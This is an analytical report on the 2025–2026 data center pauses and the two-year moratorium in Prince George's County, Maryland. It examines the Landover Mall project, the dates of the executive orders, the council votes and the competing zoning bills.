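The jobs argument is strongest for construction workers, who would far outnumber a data center's permanent staff. Andrew Zirkle of the Tech Council, whom Cahill quoted, agreed that most of the work ends with construction. He described the permanent jobs as well paid and often unionized, but said jobs were not "the main focus." He put more weight on what AI can do, such as detecting brain injuries faster and more cheaply.

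Few supporters attended at first. Darron Witten, who had worked in data centers for 15 years, was the only one to speak at the October 25 meeting. He said the newer generators do not pollute, and the crowd booed him. Even new diesel generators emit some pollution, but the booing may have discouraged others who agreed with him from speaking.

At the July 7 council meeting, a group in neon caps and T-shirts with the slogan "Face the Future" testified that data centers use less water than opponents claim and that their economic benefits outweigh any harm. Some opponents suggested that the group might have been paid to testify. Greg Smith said he was not being paid and that it "would be nice to know" whether other speakers, on either side, were. Council chair Krystal Oriadha, who sponsored the moratorium, went further and spoke of "paid individuals" who could come every day.

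The Banner's account includes no evidence from either of them and no reply from the group. The speakers' matching clothes suggest that somebody organized them, but don't show that anyone paid them to testify. PSL had also handed out signs at the September 2025 rally. Even if the speakers were paid, they could still be right about water use.

Lerner has been much less visible than its allies. The company gave reporters the project's basic figures but did not respond when The Washington Post asked for comment on the dispute. Streetcar Suburbs News reported a Lerner projection of $53.5 million a year in local tax revenue, almost four times the $13.7 million in the project booklet. If both figures come from Lerner, the company has been inconsistent about tax revenue, its best argument for the project.

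### The effect on elected officials

The council created the Task Force in April 2025, two months before the petition, though Inside Climate News and The Banner both trace it to public anger over Landover. It more likely grew out of residents' earlier objections to the 2024 bill that would have sped up approvals.

The September 2025 pauses are better evidence of the campaign's influence. County Executive Aisha Braveboy signed her permit hold five days after the rally, and the council unanimously passed its own pause the next day. Frazier McCollum said officials paused "because they know we're watching." Blegay told The Diamondback that members had been discussing a delay since June and had to wait for their summer break to end. The campaign probably did not give the council the idea, but it made it much harder for the council to do nothing.

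Some council members also changed their positions. Jolene Ivey, who supported making it easier for data centers to enter the county when she represented Landover, now says the mall site should not have one. She says she changed her mind because she learned more about the effects. In October 2025 Oriadha told The Laurel Independent, a local newspaper, that opponents of data centers had only her vote. Nine months later the council passed her two-year moratorium, with one member opposed and others abstaining. She said the Landover proposal had "awakened everyone," though she still could not get the full ban she wanted.

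The primary election of June 23, 2026, is much weaker evidence. *Battles over data centers intensify in the Maryland State House and communities* quotes Frazier McCollum telling Ferris in April that opponents would use "our voting power." Voters in other counties did punish supporters of data centers. WTOP's *Data center frustrations cause upheaval in Maryland county primaries* (2026) reports that three commissioners in Calvert County and the council president in Frederick County lost, but it names no such race in Prince George's.

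The official results in Maryland State Archives' *Prince George's County, Maryland* (2026) show that every sitting member who ran for the county council won. Tim Adams, who would vote against the moratorium two weeks later, won 62 percent in his district. Shayla Adams-Stafford, who opposed the Landover project, won 87 percent in hers. Sydney Harrison, who had praised data center revenue in 2024, won an at-large seat by only 730 votes, but no evidence links the close result to data centers. Noah Waters, apparently the former mayor who signed the coalition's letter, came last in the same race. Fisher lost her race for state's attorney, the county's chief prosecutor.

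Other issues dominated the county's politics that month. The Banner's *In Prince George's, a mandate emerges in county government* focuses on the tax base and a fight over $30 million in parks money. Braveboy won 73 percent of the primary vote, with no Republican running, after campaigning on bringing in more commercial tax revenue. Two weeks later, her permit hold, not the council's new moratorium, was keeping the Landover project on pause.

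## The short pauses from September 2025 to June 2026

Prince George's County paused data centers twice within five days in September 2025. County Executive Aisha Braveboy ordered the permitting department, DPIE, to stop handling data center applications, and the council voted to stop new subdivision plans. The two pauses ended on different dates, which mattered for the Landover Mall site because Lerner's affiliate already had its preliminary plan and needed only permits to start building.

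### The permit hold

Braveboy signed the first order, Executive Order 42-2025, on Friday, September 12, two days after opponents rallied in Largo. That date comes from The BayNet's *Prince George's County Pauses Data Center Development Amid Growing Debate* (2025), which quotes the order. The Diamondback (2025) and other outlets put the signing on Monday, September 15, the day she announced it. The order required DPIE to stop accepting, considering or processing permit applications for qualified data centers until December 31, unless she extended or revoked it.

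In WTOP's *Amid uproar, Prince George's County putting new data center development on pause* (2025), Braveboy said she generally supported data centers "in the right locations." She also called the council's 2021 decision to speed up approvals "a huge mistake," because residents have a stake in where data centers go.

Braveboy signed the second order, Prince George's County's *Executive Order No. 1-2026* (2026), on January 23, 2026, after the first had expired. It extended the hold "from December 31, 2025 to April 30, 2026," which confirms when the first order ended and suggests that the hold continued without a break. But the new order took effect on the day she signed it, so no executive order was in force for the first 22 days of January.

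A third order moved the end date to June 30. It is unclear whether Braveboy signed it before the April 30 deadline. She signed the fourth, Order 15-2026, on June 29, and The Banner reported that it would run to September 30.

The January order applies to "any permit application for Qualified Data Centers as determined by County Staff." This covers grading permits, building permits and the final permit to occupy a building, and DPIE's staff decide which applications count. Read literally, the order could delay repairs at one of the county's five existing data centers. It does not revoke permits that DPIE has already issued.

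The hold blocked the next step for Brightseat Tech Park, but it may not have delayed Lerner much. The company had not expected to start construction before 2026 or 2027, so a hold ending in June 2026 could have fit within its schedule. Council member Wala Blegay, who sat on the Task Force, doubted that any very large data center could start operating within four or five years, given the shortage of electricity. If she was right, the hold did little to delay the opening of such a data center, but it did keep developers from breaking ground and strengthening any claim to vested rights under the old rules.

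### The council's 180-day resolution

Council members announced the second pause on the same Friday that Braveboy signed her order. In *Council Members Issue Joint Statement Supporting Temporary Pause of Data Centers*, Blegay, Oriadha and colleagues (2025) proposed a pause on "future data center projects" until the Task Force delivered its recommendations, due by November 30. On September 16, the council adopted CR-098-2025, which allowed a longer pause. It would last 180 days or until the council passed new data center legislation, whichever came first.

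Blegay explained the pause in Capital News Service's *PG County data center pause underscores local concerns about widespread impacts* (2025). She said there was "no point in having a task force" if the projects could go ahead while it worked, and she did not want developers to rush applications through before the council could legislate. The Prince George's County Data Center Task Force had already listed a pause on new applications among the options to explore after its July 9 meeting.

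The council introduced, amended and adopted the resolution on the same day, after suspending its rules and without sending it to a committee, according to Prince George's County Council's *Progress of Legislation (Resolution)* (2025). Blegay, Krystal Oriadha, Shayla Adams-Stafford, Ingrid Watson and Thomas Dernoga proposed it, and Calvin Hawkins joined as a sponsor. Dernoga and Hawkins had also sponsored the 2021 law that exempted data centers from site plan review. The vote was 8-0, according to NBC4 Washington's *'We have to set standards'* (2025), so three of the eleven members were absent or did not vote. Braveboy signed the resolution on October 7.

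Accounts of the resolution agree that it covered preliminary plans of subdivision but differ on whether it also covered permits. In Prince George's County Council's *County Council Adopts a Resolution to Pause Permits for new Data Centers* (2025), a bulletin to her constituents, Adams-Stafford first called it a pause on "any building or grading permits." But her list of what the resolution does mentions only subdivision plans, and she attributed the stop on permit applications to Braveboy's order. Conduit Street described a moratorium on both subdivision plans and permits, as did the council's June 2026 agenda in its summary of the earlier pause.

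The likeliest reading is that the resolution covered both. But for DPIE's staff, Braveboy's order was the more direct instruction.

The council's resolution could affect the Landover project only if it paused permits as well as subdivision plans, because the Planning Board had approved the project's plan 18 months earlier. FOX 5's *Prince George's County lawmakers halting data center development* reported that the council's vote had halted the project, which is true only if the resolution covered permits. Adams-Stafford was more careful, writing that the resolution did not approve any specific project and not claiming that it canceled one.

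The resolution mattered more for other developers. Blegay told WTOP that Landover was one of three large data centers then going through the process. Any that still needed a preliminary plan would have had to wait.

She also expected the companies behind the three projects to sue and called the pause "a risk," though the council was working with its lawyers. The risk was real because a resolution does not change the county code, which still allowed data centers by right in many zones. A developer could have argued that the county had to process a complete application under the law as written. But a court might well have taken longer than the pause's 180 days to rule, so a developer had little to gain from suing.

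### Where the pauses overlapped and where they did not

The council's record lists September 16 as the effective date, so the 180 days ended on March 15, 2026. If counted from Braveboy's signature on October 7, they would have ended on April 5.

The table shows which measure applied to each step, assuming that CR-098-2025 covered permits. Neither the orders nor the resolution, as the council described it, paused rezonings, detailed site plans or final plats.

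| Dates | Preliminary plans of subdivision | Grading and building permits |
|---|---|---|
| September 12–15, 2025 | No pause | Order 42-2025 |
| September 16–December 31, 2025 | CR-098-2025 | Order 42-2025 and CR-098-2025 |
| January 1–22, 2026 | CR-098-2025 | CR-098-2025 only |
| January 23–March 15, 2026 | CR-098-2025 | Order 1-2026 and CR-098-2025 |
| March 16–April 30, 2026 | No pause | Order 1-2026 |
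| May 1–June 28, 2026 | No pause | Extension to June 30 |
| June 29–July 6, 2026 | No pause | Order 15-2026 |

The gap in January was short, and the council's resolution probably covered it. Even if it did not, a developer would have had trouble using it. Braveboy's new order stopped DPIE from processing applications as well as accepting them, so an application filed on January 10 would have stalled on January 23 unless DPIE had already approved it. Approval in less than two weeks is hard to imagine for a building the size of those planned at Landover.

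The gap in the pause on subdivision plans was much more serious. It lasted 113 days, from March 16 until the council adopted the two-year moratorium on July 7. The Planning Board took less time than that to review Brightseat Tech Park, so another developer could in principle have filed a plan and won approval before the council acted again.

The council could have foreseen that 180 days would be long enough for the Task Force to finish its work but too short for the council to act on it. NBC4 Washington reported in September 2025 that members expected to take about six months to move legislation forward after the Task Force reported in November. That pointed to the end of May 2026, about eleven weeks after the resolution would expire.

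The council does not appear to have renewed the resolution. *Maryland Moratoria* (2026), an inventory of local pauses as of April 2026, records that it had expired under its own terms while the permit hold continued. The agenda entry for the two-year moratorium in Prince George's County Council's *Meeting* (2026) describes it as extending "a temporary pause," and AFRO wrote that the July vote extended the council's actions from 2025. Neither mentions a renewal. Because the pause on subdivision plans had lapsed in March, the two-year moratorium restarted it rather than extended it.

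From March 16, then, the only thing keeping the Landover project from going forward was the permit hold, which had already lapsed once.

### Whether anyone used the gaps

No data center application filed in either gap has come to public attention. Residents usually heard of projects late, so this is weak evidence that nobody filed one. The case files of the Planning Board and DPIE would show whether anyone did.

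The council was considering a remedy for this kind of secrecy. Two days after the September vote, a committee backed CB-42-2025, a bill from Dernoga, Blegay and Oriadha that would require the planning department to keep an online database of new projects for residents. It would also require developers to meet with the local council member before filing certain applications, according to Prince George's County Council's *Council Members Meet with County Executive, School Board, State Delegation* (2025). The meeting requirement would apply to detailed site plans and special exceptions, which most data centers did not need at the time, so the database would have been more useful here.

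It is unclear whether Lerner has applied for a permit to build a data center at Landover. According to Adams-Stafford, Lerner had no permit applications pending in late 2025. In July 2026, The Banner wrote that "an application to build a data center" there was on pause because of Braveboy's order, but it did not name a type of permit or a filing date. Lerner may have filed in the meantime. The date would then matter, because no executive order was in force in early January 2026. More likely, the newspaper was using "application" loosely to mean the whole project.

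### Why Braveboy kept extending the hold

The first order was set to expire a month after the Task Force's deadline, which gave officials that month to read its report. The report came out on time, but the council did not schedule a briefing on it until January 27, four days after Braveboy signed the second order. In that order, she explained that the council needed more time to review the recommendations and decide what legislation to pass.

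Five months later, Prince George's County repeated this explanation almost word for word in Order 15-2026. The main change was that the January briefing had now taken place. Both orders' titles still described the Task Force's recommendations as "forthcoming", although it had published them the previous November. In June, Braveboy gave no new reason why the council still needed time and didn't say what it had done with the time it already had. The Banner reported that by July the council had still not acted on the recommendations.

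Campaigners for a complete ban had welcomed the first pause as a win, but when Braveboy extended the hold to June 30, they called it a stalling tactic. They accused officials of delaying the decision until after the June 23 primary so that voters could not hold them to account for it.

The new deadline, June 30, fell one week after the primary, so candidates could go through the whole campaign without voting on permanent rules. But June 30 is also the last day of the county's fiscal year, a common deadline, and no public statement or document shows that Braveboy chose it with the election in mind. The delay was useful to the opponents too, because ending the hold without new rules would have let Lerner apply for permits under the old ones.

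Officials' actions after the primary are a better test of the accusation. If they had been waiting until after the election to let data centers in, they could have done so on June 30. Instead, Braveboy extended the hold six days after the vote, and the council adopted a longer pause the following week. Officials may still have been avoiding a decision, since voters went to the polls without knowing whether the council would pass a permanent ban.

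## The two-year moratorium of July 7, 2026

On June 29, 2026, the day Braveboy extended the permit hold to September 30, the County Council took up CR-066-2026, a resolution sponsored by council chair Krystal Oriadha and Thomas Dernoga to pause data centers for two years. The council adopted it on July 7 under a different title and probably with a narrower scope. That change determines whether the resolution stops anything at Landover. Published accounts of the vote summarize the adopted text without reproducing it, so it can still be read two ways.

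### What the resolution pauses

The June 29 version of the Prince George's County Council's *A Resolution Concerning Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026) covered two steps of the approval process. The Planning Board would stop handling preliminary plans of subdivision that included a qualified data center, and DPIE would stop issuing building and grading permits for one.

The pause applied to any plan that included even one data center among its proposed uses. A developer planning warehouses, shops and one server building would have had to drop the server building or hold back the whole plan. Because the category of qualified data center is so broad, the pause would have covered small server buildings as well as huge campuses. It did not cover the use and occupancy permit, but nobody could finish a building without the other permits.

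The resolution had a new title by the morning of July 7. That day's agenda entry, Prince George's County Council's *A Resolution Concerning Temporary Moratorium on Hyperscale Data Center Operation* (2026), describes a two-year moratorium on "the operation of hyperscale qualified data centers" and does not mention subdivision plans or permits.

Taken literally, this would be a strange measure, because a developer could get every approval and put up the building, and would only have to wait to switch on the servers. The pause would also apply only to hyperscale data centers, a term that the county's zoning law does not define. Unless the resolution set its own threshold, planners would have to decide whether, say, a 20-megawatt building counted. The word "hyperscale" was probably still in the resolution at the vote, since WTOP's *Prince George's Co. extends pause on hyperscale data center development*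 (2026), published that evening, also used it.

Accounts of the resolution the council adopted describe something more conventional than its title suggests. Nature Forward wrote that the resolution blocks applications for preliminary plans of subdivision and detailed site plans for two years but does nothing about permits. The Banner reported that it bars the planning department from considering or approving data center applications, and that it "supplements" Braveboy's hold on permits.

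The evidence favors Nature Forward's reading, but it isn't conclusive. The group is campaigning for a ban, so it has a reason to emphasize what the moratorium misses, and it got two dates wrong in the same article. But it quoted a phrase from the resolution, which suggests that it had the text. The Banner, which has no stake in the matter, described the same split between planning applications and permits. The council also dropped the reference to permits when it changed the title, which further supports this reading.

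The coverage of the vote gives no reason for the change. Members may have seen no need to pause permits that Braveboy had paused the week before. Or they may have been wary of lawsuits, which Council member Wala Blegay had expected over the 2025 pause. A pause on permits most hurts developers who already have their other approvals.

If Nature Forward is right, the council also added the pause on detailed site plans to the June 29 version. The pause had almost no effect in July because most data centers did not need such a plan. It would have more effect if the council required those plans again, as a bill pending since March proposed.

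### Whether the vote stopped the Landover project

Under the likelier reading of the resolution, the July vote did not stop Brightseat Tech Park, because the project had already passed the steps that the resolution pauses. Only Braveboy's permit hold was blocking it. The table applies both readings to each step.

| Step | The project on July 7, 2026 | If the pause covers only plans | If it also covers permits |
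|---|---|---|---|
| Zoning | Data centers allowed | No effect | No effect |
| Preliminary plan of subdivision | Approved in March 2024 | No effect | No effect |
| Detailed site plan | Not required | No effect | No effect |
| Final plat | Approved in October 2024 | No effect | No effect |
| Grading and building permits | Still needed | No effect | Stopped for up to two years |
| Use and occupancy permit | Needed once a building is finished | No effect | No direct effect |

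The two readings differ only in the row on permits, which determines how long Lerner must wait. If the adopted text kept the pause on permits, the company could not start building until July 2028 unless the council passed a law first. If the council dropped the pause, Lerner could apply as soon as the permit hold ended.

A literal pause on "operation" probably would not have delayed the project either, because Lerner had not broken ground and was unlikely to have a data center ready to operate before the pause expired in July 2028.

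In its account of the July 7 meeting, The Banner attributes the pause at Landover to Braveboy's order, not to the resolution the council had just adopted. Oriadha's description of the vote also suggests that the resolution did not cover Landover. She told Inside Climate News that the council agreed "no additional project should be moving forward at this time," and "additional" would be an odd word if she meant to include a project the Planning Board had approved two years earlier, though she may not have chosen it carefully. In November, WCBM was still reporting that a later rule change "could" be a major hurdle for the campus, which would have been less newsworthy if the council had already blocked its permits until 2028.

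The permit hold had 85 days left when the council voted. It was due to end on September 30, the date given in The Banner and elsewhere in the Nature Forward article, although that article's main text says September 20. If Braveboy let the hold lapse and the council passed nothing else, Lerner could then seek permits with more than 21 months of the moratorium still to run. Nature Forward warned that construction could begin during the moratorium, which was correct on its reading of the resolution. DPIE would still have had to review the applications, so September 30 was the earliest date for filing them, and any construction would have started later.

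The vote did stop developers who had no preliminary plan. Nature Forward estimates that the Planning Board takes about four months on each of the two planning steps. A developer who had to wait the full two years before applying would therefore get a preliminary plan around November 2028, more than four and a half years after Lerner got one.

Residents came to Largo to stop the Landover project, but the moratorium may have helped Lerner by blocking competing ones. A company that wants to build in the county before 2029 would have few other places to go. If Lerner means to sell the site, as it sold its land in Gainesville, the moratorium could raise the price, at least once the permit hold ends.

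The resolution might miss other sites besides Landover. Under the narrower reading, any owner whose land already has a suitable subdivision approval could go straight to DPIE for permits. Data centers generate little traffic for their size, so an approval for warehouses might also be enough for a data center. It is unclear how many such sites the county has.

### What would end the moratorium early

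The two-year moratorium ends on July 7, 2028, if counted from the day of the vote. It is about four times as long as the council's first pause.

The moratorium ends sooner if the council passes a law that addresses "the placement, construction, and operation of data center uses," according to the wording Nature Forward quotes. The Banner describes the condition more loosely as legislation to regulate data centers. The 2025 resolution had a similar provision, but the council passed no such law within the 180 days.

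The word "and" in the list of placement, construction and operation suggests that a law must deal with all three to end the moratorium. On a strict reading, a bill that only restored site plan review, or only required developers to meet the neighbors, would not end it, because it would change the procedure and leave most of the rest alone. A developer's lawyer would presumably argue that restoring site plan review did end the moratorium, because a site plan governs both where a building stands and how it is built. The council could prevent this dispute by stating in each bill whether it ends the moratorium.

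Shayla Adams-Stafford was drafting a bill that looks more like what the provision describes. The Banner reported later in July that the bill would cover site selection, infrastructure capacity and zoning, and that the planning department was reviewing it.

The law that ends the moratorium does not have to be strict. It could permanently ban data centers or allow them in half the county. Council members who want some projects to go ahead can therefore end the moratorium without voting to repeal it, provided a majority agrees on a set of rules. On September 1, WCBM's *Prince George's County debates data center regulations amid moratorium, public opposition* (2026) reported that a council member was urging county leaders to consider future data center development despite the moratorium.

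The moratorium could also end before the new rules take effect. County laws often take effect some weeks after the council adopts them, as the 2020 tax break for data centers did after 48 days. If the moratorium ended on the day the council adopted the new rules, a developer could file an application before they took effect and claim the older, looser rules. That claim could fail, because Maryland courts generally apply a change in zoning law to pending cases. The council can also prevent the gap by making the new law effective immediately, as it did when it exempted data centers from site plans in 2021.

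If the council passes nothing, the moratorium will expire in July 2028 and the rules then in the code will apply. As of July 2026, the code allowed data centers by right in many zones, mostly without a site plan. Inaction therefore favors opponents until the moratorium expires and developers afterward. A new council, elected in November 2026, will be in office for about 19 of the moratorium's 24 months.

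### The vote

The council voted on Tuesday, July 7. Nature Forward twice gives the date as July 17, but its own timeline, the council's agenda, and WTOP's report from that evening all give July 7.

Tim Adams cast the only vote against, and three members abstained, according to Carpenter, Hall and colleagues in AFRO. At most seven of the eleven members therefore voted in favor, compared with eight for the 180-day pause in September 2025, which nobody voted against.

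Neither AFRO nor The Banner named the members who abstained or explained why they did. Members could have abstained because they wanted a shorter pause or because they wanted a ban. Adams said he objected to the moratorium's length, which leaves open whether he would have supported a pause of six months or a year.

Four of the eleven council members declined to vote yes, so Oriadha overstated the agreement when she described the council as united behind stopping new projects. She was more precise when she told Inside Climate News that two years "was what the council could agree on because there's varying opinions right now."

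### Whether two years is too long

Alexander Austin of the Chamber of Commerce accepted the need for "thoughtful planning and responsible development" but wanted a shorter pause, because the county had already spent "an enormous amount of time studying the issue."

The Task Force began work on May 14, 2025, according to Prince George's County's *In Support of Recommendations Forthcoming from the Qualified Data Centers Task Force* (2026), and published its report that November. The council had the report for more than seven months before the July vote, which came a little under 14 months after the Task Force started work. The vote gave the council another 24 months.

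Blegay, who served on the Task Force, replied that its work had left "unanswered questions," including how data centers would affect the county's water. That is a good reason not to approve a large data center yet, but a weaker reason for a two-year pause, because time alone won't answer a question about water. None of the descriptions of the resolution mentions a new study or a deadline for a bill. A state study of the industry's effects on air, water and the power grid was due on September 1, less than two months after the vote.

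In 2024, Sydney Harrison used Virginia's data center revenue to argue for faster approvals. In July 2026 he still cited that revenue and still wanted a broader tax base for the county, but he said nobody fully understood the effects of building data centers close to homes, "particularly over the next two decades." A council is unlikely to pass a moratorium long enough to gather that evidence, but the county could learn something from Virginia's older data centers in less than two years.

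Harrison proposed using the time for another task force, which would draft the terms that the county would demand from any developer and study how the county could generate more of its own energy cleanly. He wanted the task force to work for two years, which would leave the council no time to turn its findings into law before the moratorium expired.

The early-ending provision is the best reply to the Chamber. Two years is a maximum, and if the council has studied the matter enough, it can legislate in the autumn and end the pause. But a company deciding whether to buy land needs to know when it can apply and under what rules, and the resolution sets neither. A fixed one-year pause might have been easier to plan around than one that could last from a few months to two years.

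Some speakers warned that a long pause could discourage investment. That is plausible for data center companies, which could build elsewhere, but AFRO's account of the meeting includes no estimate of what the county might lose. In 2025, The BayNet reported that Northern Virginia had several hundred data centers, compared with fewer than 50 in all of Maryland, and industry leaders were already warning that Maryland could fall further behind.

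That summer, though, Virginia was also becoming less welcoming to data centers. Venable's *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), a law firm's note to developers and investors, describes Virginia's Prince William and Frederick counties as preparing to end by-right approval of data centers. Front Royal and Warren County had adopted a moratorium in June. On July 22 the supervisors of Loudoun County, which has more data centers than almost anywhere, voted 6-1 to have their staff study a pause. A developer who gave up on Prince George's would still have found land in the region, but not the easy approvals Virginia was known for.

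A two-year moratorium also carries more legal risk for the county than a 180-day one, because it is long enough for a developer to find a lawsuit worthwhile.

Prince George's has stronger legal authority to impose a moratorium than its Virginia neighbors. Venable attributes the difference to home rule, a general power of self-government that Maryland grants its counties. Virginia follows the stricter Dillon's Rule, under which local governments have only the powers that the state has clearly given them. Loudoun's county attorney, Leo Rogers, told the supervisors that moratoria are illegal in Virginia except in narrow circumstances, such as a water crisis in Virginia Beach.

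Although Prince George's has home rule, its power over land use still comes from the state legislature, so a developer could argue that the legislature never gave the council the power to suspend zoning rights by resolution. Rogers also told his board that a pause probably could not cover applications that staff approve without a board vote. He was talking about Virginia law, but Prince George's had a similar weakness, because by July 2026 the Landover project needed only staff approvals.

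### What delay does for electricity customers

David Lapp, Maryland's People's Counsel, represents households in disputes over utility rates. He supported the county moratoriums because data centers can raise other customers' bills, and regulators have not finished writing the rules meant to prevent this. He told Inside Climate News that any delay in construction gives regulators more time.

The Maryland Public Service Commission oversees the cost of the local lines that deliver power to homes and businesses, and it is drafting rules for data centers. Federal regulators oversee the cost of long-distance transmission and the wholesale power market, and they have ordered grid operators to propose changes. If a large data center connects before either group finishes, households could pay for equipment that the data center needed.

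Lapp's argument does not depend on whether data centers are good for the county, so a council member who wanted the tax revenue could agree with him and vote for a pause. Lapp also said that even if the United States must build quickly to stay ahead in AI, as some people say, somebody has to pay, and "it should not be ordinary households."

Prince George's shares a power grid with Virginia, which limits what a county moratorium can do. Oriadha herself said that county residents were already paying more because of data centers in neighboring jurisdictions, and that only national regulation could fix it, "because the grid doesn't know what jurisdiction you're in." A county pause can only avoid adding to the problem, and how much it avoids depends on which projects it stops. The Landover campus, at up to 820 megawatts, would affect the grid far more than a handful of small server buildings,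 but the July vote probably left it to Braveboy's order.

The delay also helps only if regulators finish before the moratorium ends. It ends after two years or when the council passes a law, whichever comes first, and neither date depends on when the state and federal rules are finished. The council could pass a zoning law in a few months and reopen the county to data centers while the rules on who pays for the power are still in draft.

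### Why some residents still want a ban

Oriadha called the moratorium a compromise. "I support a full ban," she told Inside Climate News, and promised to keep arguing for one. She said at the meeting that the community had "spoken loud and clear" against data centers, although supporters also testified that day.

Taylor Frazier McCollum objected to the compromise, calling the moratorium a "temporary stalling tactic," and told The Banner that she wanted a ban across Maryland. At the council meeting, she warned that data centers would do even more damage to the ecosystem in the county's rural and agricultural zones. Nature Forward reported that the Party for Socialism and Liberation and other residents would keep organizing for "a complete ban–not another moratorium."

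Her criticism has some force, because the zoning rules she objects to would still be there in July 2028 if the council did nothing. Opponents of data centers therefore have to win a vote before the moratorium ends. A later council could repeal a ban, but supporters would have to get a new bill through a public vote to do it.

A survey offers the campaigners some support, though how much is unclear. The NAACP and its partners surveyed residents of Maryland and Virginia for a reply to the Task Force's report. Nature Forward reports that 75 percent did not want a data center in their community even if developers met their demands, but it does not say how many people responded or how the researchers found them. If the survey went out through groups already fighting data centers, the figure would be weak evidence of opinion across the county. Respondents in Prince George's also asked for continuous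 environmental monitoring and more renewable energy, conditions for running a data center that would be pointless under a ban.

The main alternative to a ban is a set of enforceable conditions. The Task Force recommended that the county write minimum requirements into law and then negotiate a community benefit agreement for each project, a contract in which the developer promises money, jobs or protections to the surrounding area. The Banner's later article describes an agreement for a data center under construction in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, that caps daily water use and limits generator testing to the daytime. City officials took several months to negotiate it, and many residents complained that they had too little say.

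Frazier McCollum doubts that anyone would enforce such a contract in Prince George's. She asked which agency would measure the noise and who would impose the fines, and said that a $100,000 fine would be "a slap on the wrist" for a billion-dollar company. That fine would indeed be small, at 0.002 percent of the $5 billion that Lerner's campus would cost. But a contract can set larger penalties or let the county shut down equipment that exceeds the limits. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law at Columbia University, which publishes a guide to these agreements, recommends spelling out how the parties will monitor and enforce them.

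Christopher Jordan of the National League of Cities told The Banner that local governments have more leverage over developers than they might realize. That leverage comes mostly from approvals a developer still needs. A company starting a new project in Prince George's would need a preliminary plan, which the moratorium blocks, so it would have good reason to offer the county something in return for a law that reopened the process. Lerner already has its preliminary plan, but it also has a reason to negotiate while the permit hold lasts. Without the hold, it would need only permits, which DPIE issues to applicants who meet the written standards, even if they have made no commitments to neighbors.

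## The laws proposed and passed after the vote

After the July vote, council members took up two opposing data center bills. Wanika Fisher proposed terms for building on rural land, which could have ended the moratorium early. Council chair Krystal Oriadha proposed restoring the detailed site plan, a review that the council had dropped for most data centers in 2021. In the autumn, the council passed a law restoring that review, as Oriadha had proposed. The law appears to apply to the Landover project, which the moratorium probably did not cover.

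### Fisher's amendment for rural land

Fisher's draft amendment to the zoning ordinance went before the Planning Board about two weeks after the council adopted the moratorium. The Banner reported that it would limit data centers in agricultural and residential zones to certain properties, such as those with high-voltage transmission lines or sanitary landfills, and sites "officially designated as a Brownfield." A brownfield is usually land that is hard to reuse because of known or suspected pollution. The Landover site is not in an agricultural or residential zone.

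The county already allowed data centers on some rural land. The table compares the amendment with the rules the county's Task Force listed in November 2025, assuming that "residential" meant the rural residential zone.

| Subject | Code in July 2026 | Fisher's amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Rural residential land | Sites of at least 25 acres | Only certain sites, such as those with transmission lines, landfills or brownfield status |
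| Agricultural land | Sites of at least 125 acres next to a 500-megawatt power facility | The same kinds of site |
| Distance from homes and places of worship | Existing minimums | Larger minimums |
| Detailed site plan | Required only on agricultural land | Not required above 200 acres |
| Community benefit agreement | Not required | Required, but with no set terms |

The amendment would have been stricter about location than the existing code on rural residential land, but probably looser on farmland, because transmission lines are much more common than 500-megawatt power facilities.

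The exemption above 200 acres is harder to defend. Agricultural land was the only land where the code still required a detailed site plan, and Fisher would have dropped that requirement for the largest sites there. A 200-acre campus built as densely as Lerner's would have 9.4 million square feet of floor space, though a rural campus would probably be more spread out and its buildings might be farther from any neighbor. Even so, it would be odd to require a hearing for a 150-acre project but not for a 250-acre one.

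Planning staff asked the board to oppose the amendment. Heather Urwiller of the planning department called it "a targeted approach" rather than comprehensive legislation, and said it conflicted with the moratorium the council had just passed. The amendment did not define "brownfield," so planners could not tell which land would qualify. Staff also expected worse air quality and more noise, and found the amendment inconsistent with the Task Force's recommendations.

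I think Urwiller's objection to the benefit agreements is the most serious. Fisher's amendment would have required developers to sign one, but it set no minimum terms and gave residents no defined part in the negotiations. A developer could have met the requirement with a small donation unless the county insisted on more.

Fisher wanted data centers away from dense neighborhoods, which addresses one of the complaints about Landover. But steering them toward landfills could add to campaigners' fear that officials would spare Landover by putting data centers in the polluted south of the county instead.

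Tom Clark, political director of the electrical workers' union IBEW Local 26, was the only person to speak for the amendment at the hearing. Imara Crooms, a local organizer who had lost a council race in June, said nobody there was against growth but that it had to "serve the public good." The board then voted unanimously to accept the staff's analysis without taking a position on the amendment. A recommendation from the board would not have bound the council.

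Fisher argued that the moratorium applied only while the county had no data center regulations, and that her amendment provided them. That is a generous reading of the early-ending provision, which calls for a law on placement, construction and operation. Her amendment dealt with placement in two zones and left operation mostly to agreements with no set terms. Henry Wixon, a Glenn Dale resident, told the board that comprehensive legislation should also cover electricity, water, air pollution and environmental justice.

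If Fisher was right, though, the amendment could have had effects far outside the two zones. The published descriptions of the provision do not limit the reopening to land that the new law covers. Developers could then have filed plans for industrial and commercial sites under rules that Fisher had not changed. County Executive Aisha Braveboy would also have lost her stated reason for the permit hold, which was to give the council time to legislate. The amendment could therefore have made permits possible at Landover, even though it did not apply there.

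Fisher had introduced the legislation by September 1, according to WCBM. She told the council to be open-minded "so we're not left behind," and said the county's budget problems meant it could not ignore any source of revenue. Braveboy and Ed Burroughs, a former council chair, had also pointed to the economic benefits.

The budget argument is a reasonable case for planning ahead, but new data centers would do little to reduce the current deficit. Wala Blegay estimated in 2025 that a very large data center would take at least four or five years to start operating. A project without a site would take longer, and the county would collect most of the tax on its servers only after they were installed.

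Oriadha opposed lifting the moratorium. "We don't know what the consequences long term are going to be for health," she said, and she thought the industry was building faster than anyone could prepare the infrastructure. There is no public sign that the council passed Fisher's bill. News reports in November still described data centers in the county as paused, which suggests her bill had not ended the moratorium. Term limits require Fisher to leave office in December 2026, so another member would have to take up the proposal.

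### Oriadha's bill to bring back site plans

The council's other bill, CB-019-2026, was introduced in March (Nature Forward, 2026), before the moratorium. Its agenda entry, Prince George's County Council's *An Ordinance Concerning Use Regulations* (2026), lists a single purpose, "repealing the exemption from detailed site plan review for qualified data centers."

The council's planning committee held the bill on April 2 and did not return to it until September 17. Red Tape Recordings' *Planning, Housing and Economic Development Committee* (2026), an automatic transcript of the September meeting, shows that Oriadha now had amendments on vested rights, which let some owners finish a project under old rules. She wanted no data center in the county to benefit from the 2021 exemption, regardless of when the project had started.

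The Planning Board took no position on this bill either. A committee staff member reported that the county's Office of Law had found no legal obstacle to it, but she said this before the lawyers presented the amendments, so the finding may cover only the original draft. The original repealed an exemption for future applications, while the amendments apply to projects that already have approvals, where a lawsuit would be most likely.

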